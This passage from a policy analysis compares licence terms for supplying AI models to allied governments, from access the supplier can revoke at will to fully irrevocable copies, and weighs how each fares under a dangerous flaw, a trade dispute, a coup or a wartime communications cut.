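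Payments discourage wrongful cut-offs only if the party that decides also pays. American arms-sale terms meet this condition to a limited extent, because Washington pays its suppliers' termination costs if it cancels or suspends a sale. But under the same clause, merely stopping deliveries does not count as a suspension, and under another, Washington is not liable when export licences are withdrawn before the goods leave. A supplier facing large payments might also hesitate to stop a model that was dangerous. The licence should therefore require no payment if the supplier had good evidence when it acted, even if that evidence later proved wrong.

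### A promise to withhold only future models

The supplier could also promise never to shut off a version it has delivered, while keeping the right to refuse the next one. This resembles the American arms-sale terms, under which the right to suspend ends at delivery. It also fits the wording of the assurance to India, which covered access "once it is provided".

The promise is much stronger for a delivered copy than for hosted access. A developer that hosts the model would have to keep an old version running for years, and Commerce could still order it to stop. Once the customer has an air-gapped copy, or a sealed model and its keys, the supplier has no way to break the promise.

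A supplier that could withhold new releases but not revoke the current version would still have some leverage, because the customer would fall further behind with each release it missed. But the supplier could not stop misuse of the current version. That matters less as the version ages and open-weight models catch up with it. A licence could therefore let the supplier revoke each version until 12 months after its release, or until independent testers find that an open-weight model matches it in dangerous abilities, whichever comes first.

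### Four licences compared

The table compares four licences, each with the form of delivery that suits it. The first covers a hosted model, and the supplier can revoke access at will. The second covers a sealed model with a 72-hour lease, which the supplier may refuse to renew only on stated safety grounds. The third gives the customer a permanent copy of the current version but lets the supplier attach conditions to updates and new models. The fourth gives the customer a permanent copy and an unconditional right to every update and new model during the contract.

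| Licence | Dangerous flaw | Trade dispute | Coup in the allied country | War with communications cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocable at will | Supplier stops the model within minutes | Supplier state can threaten a cut-off | Supplier stops the model within minutes | Model is lost with the link |
| Revocable on stated safety grounds | Model stops within 72 hours | Model keeps running, unless the supplier state invents a safety reason | Model stops within 72 hours, if a coup is a stated ground | Model stops within 72 hours |
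| Current version irrevocable, updates conditional | Supplier can offer a fix but cannot make the customer install it | Current model is safe, but the next one is at risk | New rulers keep the current model but get no successor | Model keeps running |
| Fully irrevocable | Supplier must offer a fix but cannot make the customer install it | Current model is safe, and the supplier owes the next one unless an export order blocks it | New rulers keep the model and can demand its successors | Model keeps running |

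No licence passes all four tests. The first licence handles a dangerous flaw and a coup best, but offers the customer nothing in a dispute or a war. The fourth licence gives a new regime a contractual claim to better models, which is hard to justify even for a close ally. It also promises more than a developer can guarantee, since the Commerce Department can block the next shipment.

The second licence depends heavily on who judges the safety grounds, such as whether a coup has taken place. American law restricts aid to a country after its military overthrows an elected leader, but in 2013 the Obama administration chose not to decide whether the Egyptian army's removal of President Mohamed Morsi was a coup. A supplier state could likewise overlook a takeover by friendly officers, or call a disputed election a coup if it disliked the winner. The licence could reduce this discretion by having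 the neutral body judge whether the people holding the keys are still those the constitution authorises.

The third licence gives an ally most of what it needs for routine administration and military planning. It is a poor choice for a new model with unusual abilities in cyber-attack or biology, because the supplier may discover a serious flaw in the first weeks. A government could combine the second and third licences by taking a short lease on the newest model and keeping a permanent copy of an older one. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* similarly expects countries to combine "assured access arrangements" with domestic capacity, and suggests that this capacity may itself deter suppliers from cutting off access.

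### Terms that conflict

Some of these promises cannot appear in the same licence. If the supplier must be able to stop a model within two hours, it cannot also guarantee that the model will run for 30 days without a connection, because the machine stops receiving renewals whether the supplier refuses them or a cable is cut. A clause that extends the lease in an emergency would help only if someone inside the country could activate it, and the leaders of a coup might declare an emergency too. The customer can avoid the conflict by holding a second model that never needs renewal, but would then have to use an older version in wartime.

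Guaranteed notice also conflicts with instant suspension, but the parties can solve this by setting a separate notice period for each ground for suspension. Confidentiality is harder to reconcile with a ban on misuse, because the supplier can't enforce the ban if it has no way to detect misuse. If a ministry insists on complete secrecy, the supplier has to trust it not to misuse the model, and may reasonably offer it a less dangerous one.

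The third licence, which separates fixes from new models, creates another conflict. Repairing a model such as Claude means training a replacement. If the replacement is also more capable, the supplier and customer could disagree over whether it is a new model that the supplier may withhold or a security fix owed under the contract. The licence could guarantee updates to the separate safeguards and the surrounding software. It could also require the supplier to offer a repaired version with roughly the same abilities, as measured by a named test.
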